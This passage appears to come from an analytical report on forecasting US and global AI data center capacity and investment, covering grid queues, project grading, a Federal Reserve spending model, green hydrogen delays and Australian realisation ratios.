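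SemiAnalysis points out that its forecasts barely changed while the headlines spread. Over six months, its estimate of North American capacity at the end of 2026 moved by about 1% for data centers that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for those they lease. This stability doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. SemiAnalysis sells a dataset that competes with Sightline's, and the evidence behind its totals is mostly private. It also says that it "successfully predicted" the cloud company CoreWeave's 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026, but it wrote this in June, when the prediction had matched only CoreWeave's guidance.

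Later counts support parts of both arguments. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026), which uses data from the research firm Aterio, found that 2.2 GW opened in the United States in the first quarter. That is slightly faster than the average pace in 2025, when 8.5 GW opened, but well below the pace needed to open 12 GW in a year. The Register reported that the investment bank Jefferies counted 24 GW scheduled for 2026, half of it under construction. According to Data Center Frontier's *Reports*, the property broker JLL counted 66 GW under construction in North America, although much of that will open after 2026.

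| Count | Area | Due in 2026 | Under construction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sightline Climate, February | World | 16 GW | 5 GW |
| Sightline, through Bloomberg, April | United States | Up to 12 GW | About 4 GW |
| Aterio, through Goldman Sachs, May | United States | 13.6 GW | Not given |
| Jefferies, through The Register, June | United States | 24 GW | 12 GW |
| JLL, through Data Center Frontier, August | North America | Not given | 66 GW, any opening date |

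Sightline's figure for construction was probably too low, since Jefferies found three times as much for the same country and year. But Sightline was probably right that a large share of the promised capacity would not open in 2026, and SemiAnalysis had left much of it out for the same reason. Full-year counts will show how much did open. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations* (2026) gives a headline figure of 25 GW "absorbed" in the first half of 2026, but this measures capacity leased rather than capacity opened.

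Forecasters can also mistake old counts for new ones. In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) reported that a firm called Currence had found 5 of 16 GW "currently under construction". Currence is Sightline's new name (ESG Today, *Climate Tech Funding Surges on Data Center Demand for Power*), and the figures were the ones Sightline had given in February. A careless forecaster could have taken the story for independent confirmation of them.

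### The Texas connection queue

Grid connection requests are an even less reliable guide. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had about 226 GW of requests from large customers in December 2025 (Wang, 2025, *Texas large load requests up 270% in 2025 on data center growth*). By April 2026 it had more than 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand of about 85 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that to be "phantom" demand. Adding the remaining 99 GW or so would still more than double the state's peak demand.

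Very little of the capacity in the queue is in use. In March 2026, ERCOT had approved 9.0 GW to draw power and observed 3.9 GW doing so, according to lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, an unofficial compilation of the operator's slides. The site calls this a 0.9% "funnel from request to reality". That figure is a poor guide to how many projects will succeed, because most of the requests were less than a year or two old, too recent for any developer to have finished the buildings.

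Some of the excess comes from duplicate applications, which inflate both the pipeline and the apparent failure rate. Goldman Sachs notes that developers often apply in several regions and go ahead only at the best site. A company that wants one 1 GW campus and applies in three places adds 3 GW to the queues. When it chooses a site, it withdraws 2 GW of requests, which can look like two cancellations even though the company is building everything it wanted.

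A single project can also appear under several names. Oracle's planned campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, is known as Project Jupiter and belongs to the Stargate program. STACK Infrastructure is the developer, a company called Acoma filed the air permits, and another called Green Chile Ventures signed the gas pipeline agreement. Software that collects filings and press releases could easily count the campus more than once.

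Texas tried to discourage speculative requests with Senate Bill 6, a 2025 law that requires large customers to prove site control, pay a study fee of at least $100,000 and agree to cut their use when the grid is short of power. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that speculative filings then began to slow, and the totals are consistent with this. The queue grew by about 184 GW between December and April but by only 64 GW between April and early August. Other things could have caused the slowdown, and the law did not shrink the queue.

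A stricter test did reduce the number of projects. In June 2026 Texas approved a process for studying large customers in groups, starting with one called Batch Zero. Inside Climate News' *ERCOT Says Abbott's Data Center Audit Will Be Done in December* reports that to qualify, a developer had to show control of its site and either purchase orders or delivery schedules for major equipment. It also had to post $50,000 per megawatt. The utility Oncor had nearly 300 GW of requests, of which about 44 GW qualified, according to Utility Dive. The test removed about 85% of Oncor's requests, but the remainder, from this one utility's customers, still equaled about half the state's record demand.

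ERCOT also considered multiplying expected demand by a historical "realization rate", the share of data centers and similar customers that had started drawing power when expected. It instead recommended planning around the projects that qualified for Batch Zero, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*. Unlike a single average rate, this approach takes account of the evidence for each project. The process then had to wait for the governor's audit, which ERCOT aimed to finish in December.

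### Grading each project

A forecaster can apply the same idea to any list by grading each project. The scheme below combines SemiAnalysis's test of land, power and permits with the Batch Zero requirements and the physical signs that Epoch AI looks for. The exact boundaries between grades are a matter of judgment.

| Grade | Evidence so far | Evidence that moves it up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Announced | A press release, non-binding letter or place in a grid queue | A land purchase, long lease or exclusivity agreement |
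| 2. Site secured | Control of the land | A firm source of power, or approved construction and air permits |
| 3. Ready to commit | At least two of land, power and permits | Deposits on major equipment, completed financing or a binding customer contract |
| 4. Committed | Orders or contracts that are costly to abandon | Images of foundations and walls, not only cleared land |
| 5. Under construction | Buildings going up | Installed cooling, a finished substation and signs of use |
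| 6. Operating | Computers running | None needed |

The forecaster has to remove duplicates before grading projects. Matching projects by location works better than matching them by name, as Project Jupiter shows, but it misses duplicates when a company has applied to build the same campus in three states. To catch those, the forecaster needs to compare each sponsor's total requests with what it has the customers or money to build.

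Each phase of a campus needs its own grade. Cloudburst broke ground on its first 50 MW in November 2025, but that is weak evidence about whether it will build the other 1,150 MW. The first phase still had no building shell in June 2026, so it belonged between grades 4 and 5. A project that has only a place in the Texas queue is grade 1, while one that meets the Batch Zero requirements could be grade 3 or 4, depending on its power supply and how much of the equipment the developer has ordered.

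Grades should also fall when the evidence weakens. For example, Epoch AI's images showed that Microsoft had paused the second phase of its Wisconsin campus in January 2025. If a small developer announces a project and then says nothing about it for a year, the project should stay at grade 1 or be removed from the list. Silence from a hyperscaler means less, because these companies now order transformers and switchgear well before they start building and seldom need publicity to attract customers.

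The opening date needs a separate entry, since a well-funded project can still be years late. In June 2026 Oracle told investors that Project Jupiter would deliver capacity in the first half of 2027. By then it had withdrawn its applications for gas turbines in favor of fuel cells, and the pipeline that would supply them faced a full federal review. Knuhtsen and colleagues kept the project in their forecast but moved the date of its first power to 2029.

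For projects without such a specific obstacle, typical build times give a reasonable first estimate of the opening date. Goldman Sachs estimates that building takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, so a project that received them in December 2026 would probably open in the second half of 2028. A developer that spends heavily could shorten the build to as little as a year.

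## Converting planned projects into expected spending

A graded list of data centers shows which projects sponsors will probably build, but not how much they will spend in a given quarter. To estimate that, a forecaster needs to know how many sponsors will drop their plans, when the others will start building, and how quickly they will spend the money. Brandsaas and colleagues at the Federal Reserve estimated each of these from past projects and used the estimates to forecast total US data center investment. Forecasters can now check that forecast against official figures for the first half of 2026.

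### From a plan to monthly spending

The project records come from Dodge Construction Network, which follows construction projects from early planning to completion. They cover 3,916 data center projects from 2003 to September 2025. Dodge's cost figures for planned projects seem to include the computers as well as the building. Federal Reserve staff checked this by comparing the figures for the largest recent plans with costs they found online.

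Until 2023 these plans were small. Sponsors added about $7 billion of new plans a year between 2019 and 2022, and the average project cost $114 million. They added almost $300 billion in 2024 and more than $900 billion in the first nine months of 2025, when the average project cost a little under $2 billion.

The model puts each project in one of four stages: planning, under construction, completed or abandoned. A sponsor either abandons a plan or builds and completes it. The model treats a plan as abandoned if construction has not started within 48 months, because about 95% of the projects that ever start do so by then.

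Total spending in any month is a sum over the projects under construction:

Spending in month *t* = Σ (*V* ÷ *T*), for every project under construction in month *t*

Each project spends *V*/*T* per month from start to completion, where *V* is its total cost and *T* is the number of months it takes to build. It spends nothing before or after.

The table gives the historical averages, with the number of projects behind each one in brackets.

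| | All projects | Projects over $250 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abandonment rate | 33% (1,711) | 30% (169) |
| Months from plan to start | 11 (981) | 15 (113) |
| Months from start to completion | 9 (715) | 20 (48) |

The model applies the 33% and the 11 months to every plan, whatever its size. It lets build time rise with cost, using an equation fitted to the completed projects:

*T* = 19.15 + 2.15 × ln *V*

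with *V* in billions of dollars. Doubling a project's cost adds about a month and a half.

Suppose a $1 billion plan enters the records in January 2025. In the model, construction starts 11 months later, in December. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so the project takes about 19 months and spends $1 billion ÷ 19, or about $53 million a month, through June 2027. The sponsor has a one-in-three chance of abandoning the plan, so expected spending is 67% of that amount, or about $35 million a month. Expected spending is therefore $35 million in 2025, $423 million in 2026 and $212 million in 2027.

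A project of this kind will spend either about $53 million a month or nothing, so the $35 million average is useful only when a forecaster adds up many projects.

Assuming a constant rate of spending is a compromise between buildings, where much of the spending comes early, and computers, which tend to arrive later. According to Census Bureau estimates that Brandsaas and colleagues cite, about half the value of a very large building that takes over three years to build is typically completed in the first year. But if 70% of the $1 billion went to equipment that all arrived in the last six months, spending would be only $16 million a month for the first 13 months and then about $132 million a month. During a surge of new projects, a model with constant spending would then forecast too much spending in the early months.

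### The forecast for mid-2026

Brandsaas and colleagues ran the model 1,000 times. In each run, every plan had about a 33% chance of being abandoned. On average across the runs, investment rose from an annual rate of $180 billion in the fourth quarter of 2025 to $370 billion in the second quarter of 2026. (An annual rate is what a year's spending would total at that quarter's pace.) It had been about $60 billion at the end of 2024.

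For the second quarter of 2026, the middle 90% of the runs fell between $240 billion and $450 billion. The results formed two clusters because a few projects, such as Stargate, are so much larger than the rest that the total depends heavily on whether they go ahead.

In a simplified case, ordinary projects will spend $250 billion, and there is a 67% chance that a sponsor will build one giant project that spends another $150 billion. Total spending is then $400 billion with the giant project and $250 billion without it. The mean is about $350 billion, although the total can never be that amount, and the median is $400 billion. The median in the real simulations was also above the mean, for the same reason.

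Plans made after September 2025 hardly affect these figures, but the model's average for the end of 2027 ranges from about $360 billion to $930 billion depending on the assumed inflow of new plans.

### Comparing the forecast with official data

The US national accounts don't report data center investment as a single item, so Brandsaas and colleagues estimated it. They fitted a linear trend to business spending on computers from 2015 to 2022 and counted any spending above the trend as data center equipment. They then added spending on data center buildings.

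The same method works for 2026. *Private fixed investment*, a table in the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED database, puts computer spending at an annual rate of $406 billion in the second quarter. Subtracting the trend line's value for that quarter, about $185 billion, leaves about $222 billion for data centers. Industrial Info Resources gives the official figure for buildings as $49.3 billion, which brings the total to about $271 billion.

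The $49.3 billion buildings figure must be an annual rate, although Industrial Info Resources describes it as spending during the quarter, because Electrical Marketing's *Data Centers Still Sizzling with a +28.7% April YOY Spending Increase* (2026) gives $50.7 billion for April alone. Treating the figure as a quarterly amount and multiplying it by four would give a total of about $419 billion and make the forecast look too low.

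Later data suggest that the $49.3 billion was itself an underestimate. Peck (2026), in *Data center boom stays red-hot*, reports that spending on data center buildings reached an annual rate of $105.2 billion in October 2026, after growing by at least 8% in each of the past five months. That growth implies a rate of at most about $72 billion in May and $77 billion in June. Spending had been rising for 11 months, so April's rate was lower than May's, and the second-quarter average was no more than about $74 billion. The table shows the range from the earlier and later data.

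| Annual rate, billions of dollars | Fourth quarter 2025 | Second quarter 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computers above trend | 145 | 222 |
| Data center buildings | 45–54 | 49–74 |
| Official total | 190–199 | 271–296 |
| Model's average forecast | 180 | 370 |

The forecast was close for the fourth quarter of 2025, just after the project records end. Two quarters later, the realisation ratio (actual spending divided by the spending first expected for the same period) was 73–80%. Actual spending was within the model's 90% range but near the bottom. Investment grew by roughly half in two quarters, while the model forecast that it would double.

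The official computer figures used here date from July and may still change. The Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles the national accounts, scheduled an annual revision for September 30 (BEA, 2026). The figures also leave out some equipment. Epoch AI adds its own estimate of networking hardware when it uses the same official data to measure data center investment, and Brandsaas and colleagues note that their measure excludes servers that companies assemble themselves. However, the measure had the same gaps in late 2025, when the forecast matched it, so these gaps probably do not explain most of the difference.

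The shortfall is slightly worse after accounting for inflation. The forecast used project costs reported by September 2025, and BEA found that the prices of everything Americans bought rose at an annual rate of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026. Higher prices should have pushed actual spending above the forecast.

### Delay explains the shortfall better than abandonment

Sponsors may have abandoned more plans than expected. But for abandonment alone to reduce the forecast from $370 billion to between $271 billion and $296 billion, the rate would have to be about 46–51%, compared with yearly rates of about 20% to 45% in the Dodge records. The required rate would be even higher because the forecast includes projects that were already under construction, which are unlikely to be abandoned.

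If every project ran two or three months late, the model's second-quarter spending would match the official figures, because the model's average rises by $190 billion in six months, or about $32 billion a month. The model assumes that every project starts about 11 months after it enters the records, but projects over $250 million took an average of 15 months. The difference is not statistically significant, but large projects account for most of the money, and an extra four months would more than explain the gap between the model and the official figures.

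Another reason the 11-month average is probably too short is that it includes only plans that have already started construction. It counts a 2024 plan that broke ground after three months but omits one from the same month that is still waiting. Most of the plans are recent, so leaving out the slow ones could lower the average considerably.

Spending on buildings also suggests that projects started late. Brandsaas and colleagues roughly estimate that buildings make up 30% of data center investment, which would be $111 billion of the $370 billion. Actual spending on buildings was only $49–74 billion in the second quarter, so buildings account for at least half of the total shortfall. If late computer deliveries had been the main problem, most of the shortfall would have been in equipment.

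By October, spending on buildings had almost reached that $111 billion, about five months late. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Monthly Construction Spending, September 2026* (2026) shows the same surge in private office construction, the category that includes data centers. Spending in that category rose from an annual rate of $115 billion in May to $146 billion in September. This does not prove that the same projects caused the increase, since some of the money may have gone to plans made after September 2025.

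### Whether abandonments are independent

In the model, each plan's chance of surviving is independent of what happens to the others. In practice, many data centers depend on the same few customers and lenders. If investors lost confidence in AI, sponsors would probably abandon many plans at once.

This matters more than it may seem. Suppose there are *N* plans of equal size, each with an abandonment rate λ, and that the correlation between any two outcomes is ρ. The standard deviation of the share that sponsors build is

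√( λ(1 − λ) × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ *N*] )

If 500 plans each have a 33% chance of being abandoned and the outcomes are uncorrelated, the standard deviation of the share abandoned is about 2 percentage points. A correlation of only 0.1 between plans raises it to 15 points, and adding more plans then barely reduces it.

The model's range is wide mainly because a few projects are enormous. Spreading the same money over hundreds of medium-sized campuses would make the range much narrower, but a loss of confidence in AI would be just as damaging. The model varies the abandonment rate between runs with a standard deviation of only one percentage point, which reflects how precisely the staff could measure the long-run average, not how much the rate changes from year to year.

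Those changes can shift the whole forecast. Brandsaas and colleagues calculate that an abandonment rate of 45% would cut average investment by about 18%, which would reduce the $370 billion to about $304 billion. By the same reasoning, a rate of 20% would raise it to about $440 billion. A forecaster could improve the range by drawing an abandonment rate for each run from past yearly rates, then simulating which projects are abandoned.

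When a company has duplicate plans for one campus, it becomes more likely to build the last as it drops the others. Total spending therefore varies less than it would if the decisions were independent. This effect probably matters for individual companies in normal times, but it does little to limit the drop in spending if a company decides it doesn't need a campus at all.

### Applying small projects' rates to very large ones

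The median project used to calculate the 33% rate cost about $10 million. Even among the 169 projects worth more than $250 million, nine out of ten cost less than about $1.1 billion. The average plan in 2025 cost almost twice that. The records therefore contain few projects as large as those that now make up most of the planned spending.

The limited evidence does not show that large projects are abandoned more often. Their abandonment rate was 30%, though with so few projects the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 37%. Brandsaas and colleagues suggest that large projects may be more sensitive to the economy but that their sponsors can usually borrow more easily, so the two effects may cancel out. Data centers are also abandoned less often than commercial buildings in general, for which Glancy and colleagues found a rate of 46%.

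The equation for build time is less well supported. It predicts that a $100 billion project would take 29 months, only ten months more than a $1 billion one. Such a project would spend about $3.4 billion a month and add $41 billion to the national annual rate of spending. Sponsors could achieve this by building parts of a campus in parallel, but only 48 projects worth more than $250 million had a recorded build time. The model also spreads the whole cost of a multi-phase campus from the date its first phase starts. If a lack of power or customers delays the later phases, the model will count their spending too early.

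Using a single abandonment rate also discards useful information. Dodge distinguishes between projects in early planning, projects in final planning and projects already seeking bids from builders, but the model applies the same 33% rate to all of them. A forecaster who knows each project's stage could estimate a separate rate for each stage. Applying the 33% rate to the Texas connection queue would be wrong.

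### Why so little green hydrogen arrived on time

Abandonment and delay can be much worse in other industries, such as green hydrogen. Green hydrogen is made from water with renewable electricity, in machines called electrolyzers. Odenweller and Ueckerdt (*The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, *Nature Energy*, 2025) tracked 190 projects that their sponsors had at some point planned to open in 2023.

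One study compared three successive editions of an IEA project database with the capacity that opened. In 2021, sponsors planned 4.3 GW of new electrolyzers for 2023. That fell to 2.6 GW a year later and 1.0 GW in 2023. Only 0.3 GW opened that year, or 7% of the original total. The share for 2022 was similar, at 6%.

That 7% measures what opened on time, so it is not comparable with the 67% of data center plans that sponsors eventually build. Of the hydrogen capacity that sponsors had announced by 2022 for opening in 2023, 3% opened on time, 76% was delayed and 21% disappeared from the database. The share that disappeared is smaller than the 33% abandonment rate for data centers, though many of the delayed projects may disappear later. If the Federal Reserve staff's 48-month rule applied to hydrogen, a plan could slip for years before it counted as abandoned.

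Almost all of the hydrogen capacity was late, whereas even Sightline expected no more than half of 2026's data center capacity to be late. Firm commitments did little to prevent delays. Among hydrogen projects that had a final investment decision or were under construction in 2022, only 8% of the capacity due in 2023 opened on schedule, and no projects without an investment decision did.

These were unusually bad years, with supply chains disrupted by the pandemic, an energy crisis in Europe, and rising interest rates. Odenweller and Ueckerdt say it will take some years to find out whether the results were exceptional. But data center developers faced the same interest rates and many of the same shortages, so the industry's own problems must explain much of the difference.

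*Green hydrogen* (2025), a summary from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, where Odenweller and Ueckerdt work, gives a lack of customers willing to pay as the main reason that so little capacity was built. Green hydrogen costs more than the fossil fuels it would replace, and a steelmaker must rebuild its plant before using it, which is hard to reverse if hydrogen stays scarce and expensive. Without signed customers, projects depend on subsidies, which governments were slow to provide. By 2023, sponsors had announced 422 GW for 2030. Odenweller and Ueckerdt estimate that building it all would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies unless governments put a price on carbon emissions.

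Failure rates also depend on the technology. Solar and wind projects fail less often because developers assemble them from many identical, mass-produced parts. Factories can also mass-produce the core of an electrolyzer, but engineers have to design much of the surrounding plant for each site. Carbon capture plants are similarly complex and have also failed often.

Data centers are closer to solar farms in this respect. Developers fill them with standard chips and reuse building designs, although the power supply often needs custom work. Their biggest advantage is that hyperscalers build them for their own use or sign long leases before a building is ready, and can pay without subsidies. Data centers that run late are typically waiting for power or equipment rather than for a buyer, which a typical late hydrogen plant may lack.

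Not every planned data center has this advantage. A developer who announces a campus before finding a tenant, as APR Energy did in Texas, has much the same problem as a hydrogen producer without a customer. Hyperscalers could also cut back if AI earned less than they expected, which would leave more developers without tenants.

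## Adding projects that nobody has announced

Brandsaas and colleagues could forecast spending in mid-2026 from the plans that sponsors had made by September 2025, but they could not do the same for late 2027, when much of the spending would come from plans that did not exist yet. A forecaster can account for those plans by assuming a rate at which new ones arrive, or by looking at how much spending earlier lists of plans missed.

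### Known plans and later plans

Investment in a future month is the total of two sums:

Investment in month *t* = Σ *p* × *x*(*t*) + Σ *N*(*s*) × *w*(*t* − *s*)

The first sum runs over the known plans. For each plan, *p* is the probability that the sponsor builds it, and *x*(*t*) is what the sponsor would then spend in month *t*. The second sum runs over every month *s* after the list ends. The inflow of new plans, *N*(*s*), is the value of the projects that enter planning in month *s*, and *w*(*a*) is the expected spending per dollar of that value *a* months later.

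In the Federal Reserve staff's model, *w* is zero for the first 11 months, while a plan waits to start. Sponsors then build two thirds of plans, typically over about 20 months, so *w* is 0.67 ÷ 20, or about 3.4 cents a month, until the project is finished.

These numbers determine when the second sum replaces the first. The records cover plans made through September 2025, and in the model the last of these start construction in August 2026. Plans made from October 2025 onward are missing, and their construction starts in September 2026. From then on, known projects finish and no others on the list start. Most would be complete by spring 2028 and the very largest by about the end of that year, so a forecast for 2029 would depend entirely on plans made after September 2025.

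The changeover is gradual because 11 months is only an average. Half of the past projects that went ahead started within six months of entering planning, and a tenth took 26 months or more. Some of the actual spending in mid-2026 therefore probably came from plans that were not on the September 2025 list. If so, the known plans fell even further short of the forecast than the realisation ratio of 73–80% suggests.

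### What no new plans would give

For their longer forecast, Brandsaas and colleagues calculated the average monthly inflow of new plans from January 2024 to September 2025. They then modeled scenarios in which new plans arrive at a quarter of that pace, the same pace, or twice the pace, and the average project stays the same size. They did not publish a scenario with no new plans, but their figures can be used to estimate one.

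Going from the same pace to a quarter of it removes three quarters of the inflow and lowers investment in late 2027 from $612 billion to $357 billion, a drop of $255 billion. Removing the last quarter should lower investment by a third of that amount, or $85 billion, to $272 billion. The same calculation gives $396 billion for late 2026.

| New plans, compared with the 2024–2025 pace | Late 2026, $ billion | Late 2027, $ billion | Share of late-2027 spending from plans made after September 2025 |
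| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (extrapolated) | 396 | 272 | 0% |
| One quarter | 413 | 357 | 24% |
| The same | 464 | 612 | 56% |
| Twice | 526 | 921 | 70% |

The dollar figures are annual rates for the fourth quarter of each year.

With no new plans, investment falls by about 31% in a year. This happens only because the list of existing plans runs out, as it did for the firm that starts ten projects a year. The calculation doesn't assume that AI becomes less profitable, or that money becomes harder to borrow or power harder to get.

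The extrapolation is approximate. Starting from the two higher scenarios instead gives $402 billion and $303 billion, a fall of 25%. But the rate at which sponsors added plans supports the first estimate. They added roughly $1.2 trillion in those 21 months, or about $57 billion a month. Once construction starts, one month's plans add $57 billion × 0.67 ÷ 20 × 12, or about $23 billion, to the annual rate of investment. In the last quarter of 2027, an average of 15 months' worth of these plans would be under construction, adding about $344 billion, close to the $340 billion that the extrapolation implies.

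The table also shows that investment in the model stays level at about $427 billion between late 2026 and late 2027 if new plans arrive at 46% of the 2024–2025 pace. Anyone who uses this model to predict a fall in 2027 is therefore also predicting that sponsors will make new plans at less than half that pace. The assumed pace of new plans also affects forecasts of US economic growth. Before subtracting imported equipment, data center investment lowers growth in 2027 by 0.2 percentage points in the lowest published scenario and raises it by 1.2 points in the highest.

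The list of known projects would matter for longer if new plans took longer to start. With a 15-month delay, the average for large plans, new plans announced at the same pace would add only about $253 billion by late 2027, and known projects would continue further into the year.

### Choosing the pace of new plans

The middle scenario, in which planning continues at "the same pace", assumes a fall of more than 40% from the 2025 level. Sponsors were making about $100 billion of plans a month in 2025, but the scenario uses the 21-month average of $57 billion, which includes the much smaller plans of 2024. Averaging over a period of rapid growth builds in stasis bias. Staying at the 2025 level would mean planning at about 1.75 times the average, and interpolating between the scenarios at that rate gives roughly $840 billion for late 2027.

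Assuming that new plans will keep growing at the same rate is no safer. They roughly quadrupled between 2024 and 2025, and two more years of that growth would bring them to an absurd $19 trillion in 2027.

Project lists from Industrial Info Resources give some idea of what sponsors have done since. The firm tracked $841 billion of US data centers due to start construction between 2025 and 2027. Five months later, its total for the same three years was $1.39 trillion, an increase of about $110 billion a month, which is close to the "twice" scenario. The number of projects rose by only 17%, so most of the increase came from larger or more expensive projects, and some of it may reflect better information about plans that already existed. By mid-2026 the firm was also seeing more postponements and cancellations, which it attributed partly to local opposition.

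Planning became more uneven during 2026. Data centers lifted US construction planning in July after a brief slowdown in June (Phillips, *Data centers lifted July's construction planning momentum*, 2026), but data center planning weakened in August (Obando, *Data center planning cooled in August as other sectors gained ground*, 2026). In October, weaker planning for data centers and warehouses caused a 9% fall in the Dodge Momentum Index, a monthly measure of planned construction (Obando, *Commercial pullback led to lower construction planning in October*, 2026). The index covers many kinds of building, so it does not measure the dollar value of new data center plans. Still, a few weak months after a very large increase are far from a drop in planning to less than half the 2024–2025 pace.

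In the model, almost every plan that affects spending in late 2027 enters the records by the end of 2026, so a forecaster with up-to-date Dodge records could by then replace the three scenarios with actual plans. The same uncertainty would still apply to 2028 and 2029.

### Measuring what firms leave out of their plans

Australia has decades of evidence on how much spending firms leave out of their reported plans. Each quarter the Australian Bureau of Statistics (ABS) asks businesses what they have spent and what they expect to spend. It publishes seven estimates for each financial year, which runs from July to June. The first comes from a survey about six months before the year begins, and the seventh is what businesses spent. Dividing the seventh estimate by an earlier one gives the earlier estimate's realisation ratio (ABS, *Predicting Private New Capital Expenditure Using Expectations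 Data*, 1994).

A forecaster multiplies the newest estimate of spending by a realisation ratio from earlier years, which is actual spending divided by the estimate. Metals Mine's *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, December 2024*, a repost of the official figures, gives a first estimate of A$148.0 billion for the year to June 2026. That was 22% below the previous year's spending of A$188.8 billion (CME Group, 2025). Actual spending rose by 11% to A$210.0 billion, according to Newsquawk's *Australian Private Capital Expenditure for 2025-26*, so the realisation ratio was 1.42.

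Applying a typical ratio would have removed most of the error. The median for first estimates from 1989 to 2020 was about 1.27, according to CEIC's *Australia Private New Capital Expenditure*. Multiplying A$148.0 billion by that ratio gives A$187 billion, which shows no growth and is still A$23 billion too low, compared with A$62 billion too low for the unadjusted plans.

The ratio works because it includes decisions that firms have not yet made or reported. Connolly and Glenn (2009), in *Indicators of Business Investment*, an article for Australia's central bank, explain that firms tend to report only the projects they are certain about. Many small businesses report no planned spending and then buy something anyway, perhaps to replace broken equipment.

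Spending on known plans can fall short even when total spending exceeds expectations. The Australian Bureau of Statistics compared planned and actual spending over six-month periods for businesses with at least 276 employees. In the second half of 1990, businesses that had reported a plan and spent something spent 23% less than they had expected. But the whole group, including businesses that had reported no plans, spent 35% more than expected. The pattern was similar, though usually weaker, in the other seven half-years the bureau examined.

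A realisation ratio therefore combines the two sums in the formula. A ratio of 1.42 could mean that businesses carried out all their plans and added another 42%, or that they carried out 80% and added 62%. Even a ratio of 1 may result from large errors that cancel out. The 73–80% for US data centers is a different kind of ratio, because the forecast behind it left almost no time for new plans to contribute. Multiplying a list of data centers by Australia's 1.27 would make no sense, since the list and the survey leave out different things.

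The Australian plans for the year to June 2027 show how quickly companies can commit to projects missing from earlier estimates. The third estimate was 15.5% above the second, an increase that the Australian Bureau of Statistics' *New capital expenditure down 3.6 per cent in June* attributed to data centers and renewable energy. The fourth, at A$223.7 billion, was 11.8% above the third, according to the bureau's *Private New Capital Expenditure and Expected Expenditure, Australia, September 2026* (2026). Expected spending for the year thus rose by 29% in six months, although higher prices may account for some of that. Purchases of server racks and processors also helped produce the largest quarterly rise in actual spending since the mining boom of 2011, according to the bureau's *Data centre investment continues to drive new capital expenditure* (2026).

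### Turning points

Realisation ratios fail when the economy changes direction. In a boom, firms underestimate how much they will add to their plans, and in a downturn they underestimate how much they will cut. A forecast for a downturn will therefore be too high if it uses a ratio from a boom.

Australia's recession in the early 1990s shows how large the error from this adjustment can be. In the survey for the last quarter of 1990, businesses expected to spend A$23.5 billion in the year to June 1992. The ratios of actual to expected spending for the five latest complete years averaged 1.48, which would have given a forecast of A$34.8 billion. Businesses actually spent A$24.2 billion, so the plans alone were 3% too low and the adjusted forecast was 44% too high.

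The end of the mining boom caused a similar failure. The first estimate for the year to June 2013 was A$165.9 billion, the highest in CEIC's data up to 2021. Multiplying it by a ratio of 1.27 would have given a forecast of about A$210 billion. Actual spending was only about A$161 billion, or 0.97 times the estimate, the lowest ratio since at least 1989.

The ABS used to publish a projection based on five-year average ratios but abandoned it. The bureau explained in *The Application of Realisation Ratios to the Survey of New Capital Expenditure* (2009) that such an average effectively gives the ratio from two and a half years ago. A projection based on it works when investment grows moderately but misleads when investment grows very fast or falls.

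*Forecasting Business Investment Using the Capital Expenditure Survey* (Cassidy, Doherty and Gill, 2012), from the Reserve Bank of Australia, estimated each year's ratio from the previous year's ratio and a survey of business conditions. These estimates were generally more accurate than those from a five-year average or the previous year's ratio alone. The bank's *Realisation Ratios in the Capital Expenditure Survey* (2013) then tested five methods on years that had not been used to fit them. A simple long-run average did best, and adjusting for business conditions did not help. The later test is probably the better guide. Conditions at the time of the survey already influence firms' plans, so the errors may come mostly from changes that nobody can see yet.

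Even forecasts based on the long-run average were sometimes far off. For mining buildings and structures in the year to June 2006, the first forecast was less than half of what companies spent, because commodity prices had risen much faster than companies expected. Five years later, the forecasts were too high. Adjusted plans pointed to growth of between 50% and 110% in this kind of spending, but it grew by about 40%. Cassidy and colleagues suggest that delays on large, complex gas projects caused the shortfall. Forecasts for AI data centers could be wrong in either direction, since demand has grown very fast and a few huge projects dominate the plans.

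### The largest data center

If nobody has announced a data center above a certain size, a forecaster who relies on a list of announced projects may also wrongly conclude that nobody will build one.

Epoch AI's series on the largest AI data center shows when it is reasonable to add unannounced projects to a forecast. From August 2024 to May 2026, the computing capacity of the largest site grew by a factor of 3.3 a year. Epoch AI then projected that Colossus 2 would become the largest site in July 2026, with 1.1 million H100-equivalents, and that no site would be clearly larger until the second half of 2027.

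| Site | Projected date | H100-equivalents | Trend at that date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Colossus 2 | July 2026 | 1.1 million | 0.9 million |
| Google's Goodnight | October 2027 | 2.0 million | 3.9 million |
| QTS Cedar Rapids | November 2027 | 3.5 million | 4.6 million |
| Meta Hyperion | January 2028 | 3.7 million | 5.3 million |

The trend figures extend Epoch AI's fitted line, which grows 3.3 times a year. Just before Goodnight is due to reach 2.0 million, the largest site would have less than a third of the capacity the trend implies. Epoch AI expects a return to trend once the last two sites open, though Hyperion would still be about 30% below the line. The growth rate is uncertain, and ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year when Epoch AI randomly varied its data to reflect measurement errors.

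The gap until late 2027 is probably real. A site big enough to beat Colossus 2 by early 2027 would almost certainly have been visible in satellite images by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimated that its data covered only 26% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of March 2026. But it looks for the largest sites first, so the chance that it missed a record-breaking one is much lower than 74%. The most likely omission is a large site outside the United States.

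In 2025, one forecaster drew the bolder conclusion from known plans that the largest AI training systems of 2027–2028 would reach only about 2 GW. The power of the largest systems had grown about sixfold every two years, from 22 MW in 2022 to 150 MW in 2024 and an expected 900 MW in 2026. Another such step would give about 5 GW in 2028. But OpenAI's announced sites totaled only about 7 GW over three years, and the company would need much of that to run its products and smaller experiments. A company that expected to need a 5 GW system would also want a single site that large, so the absence of such a site suggested that nobody was planning one.

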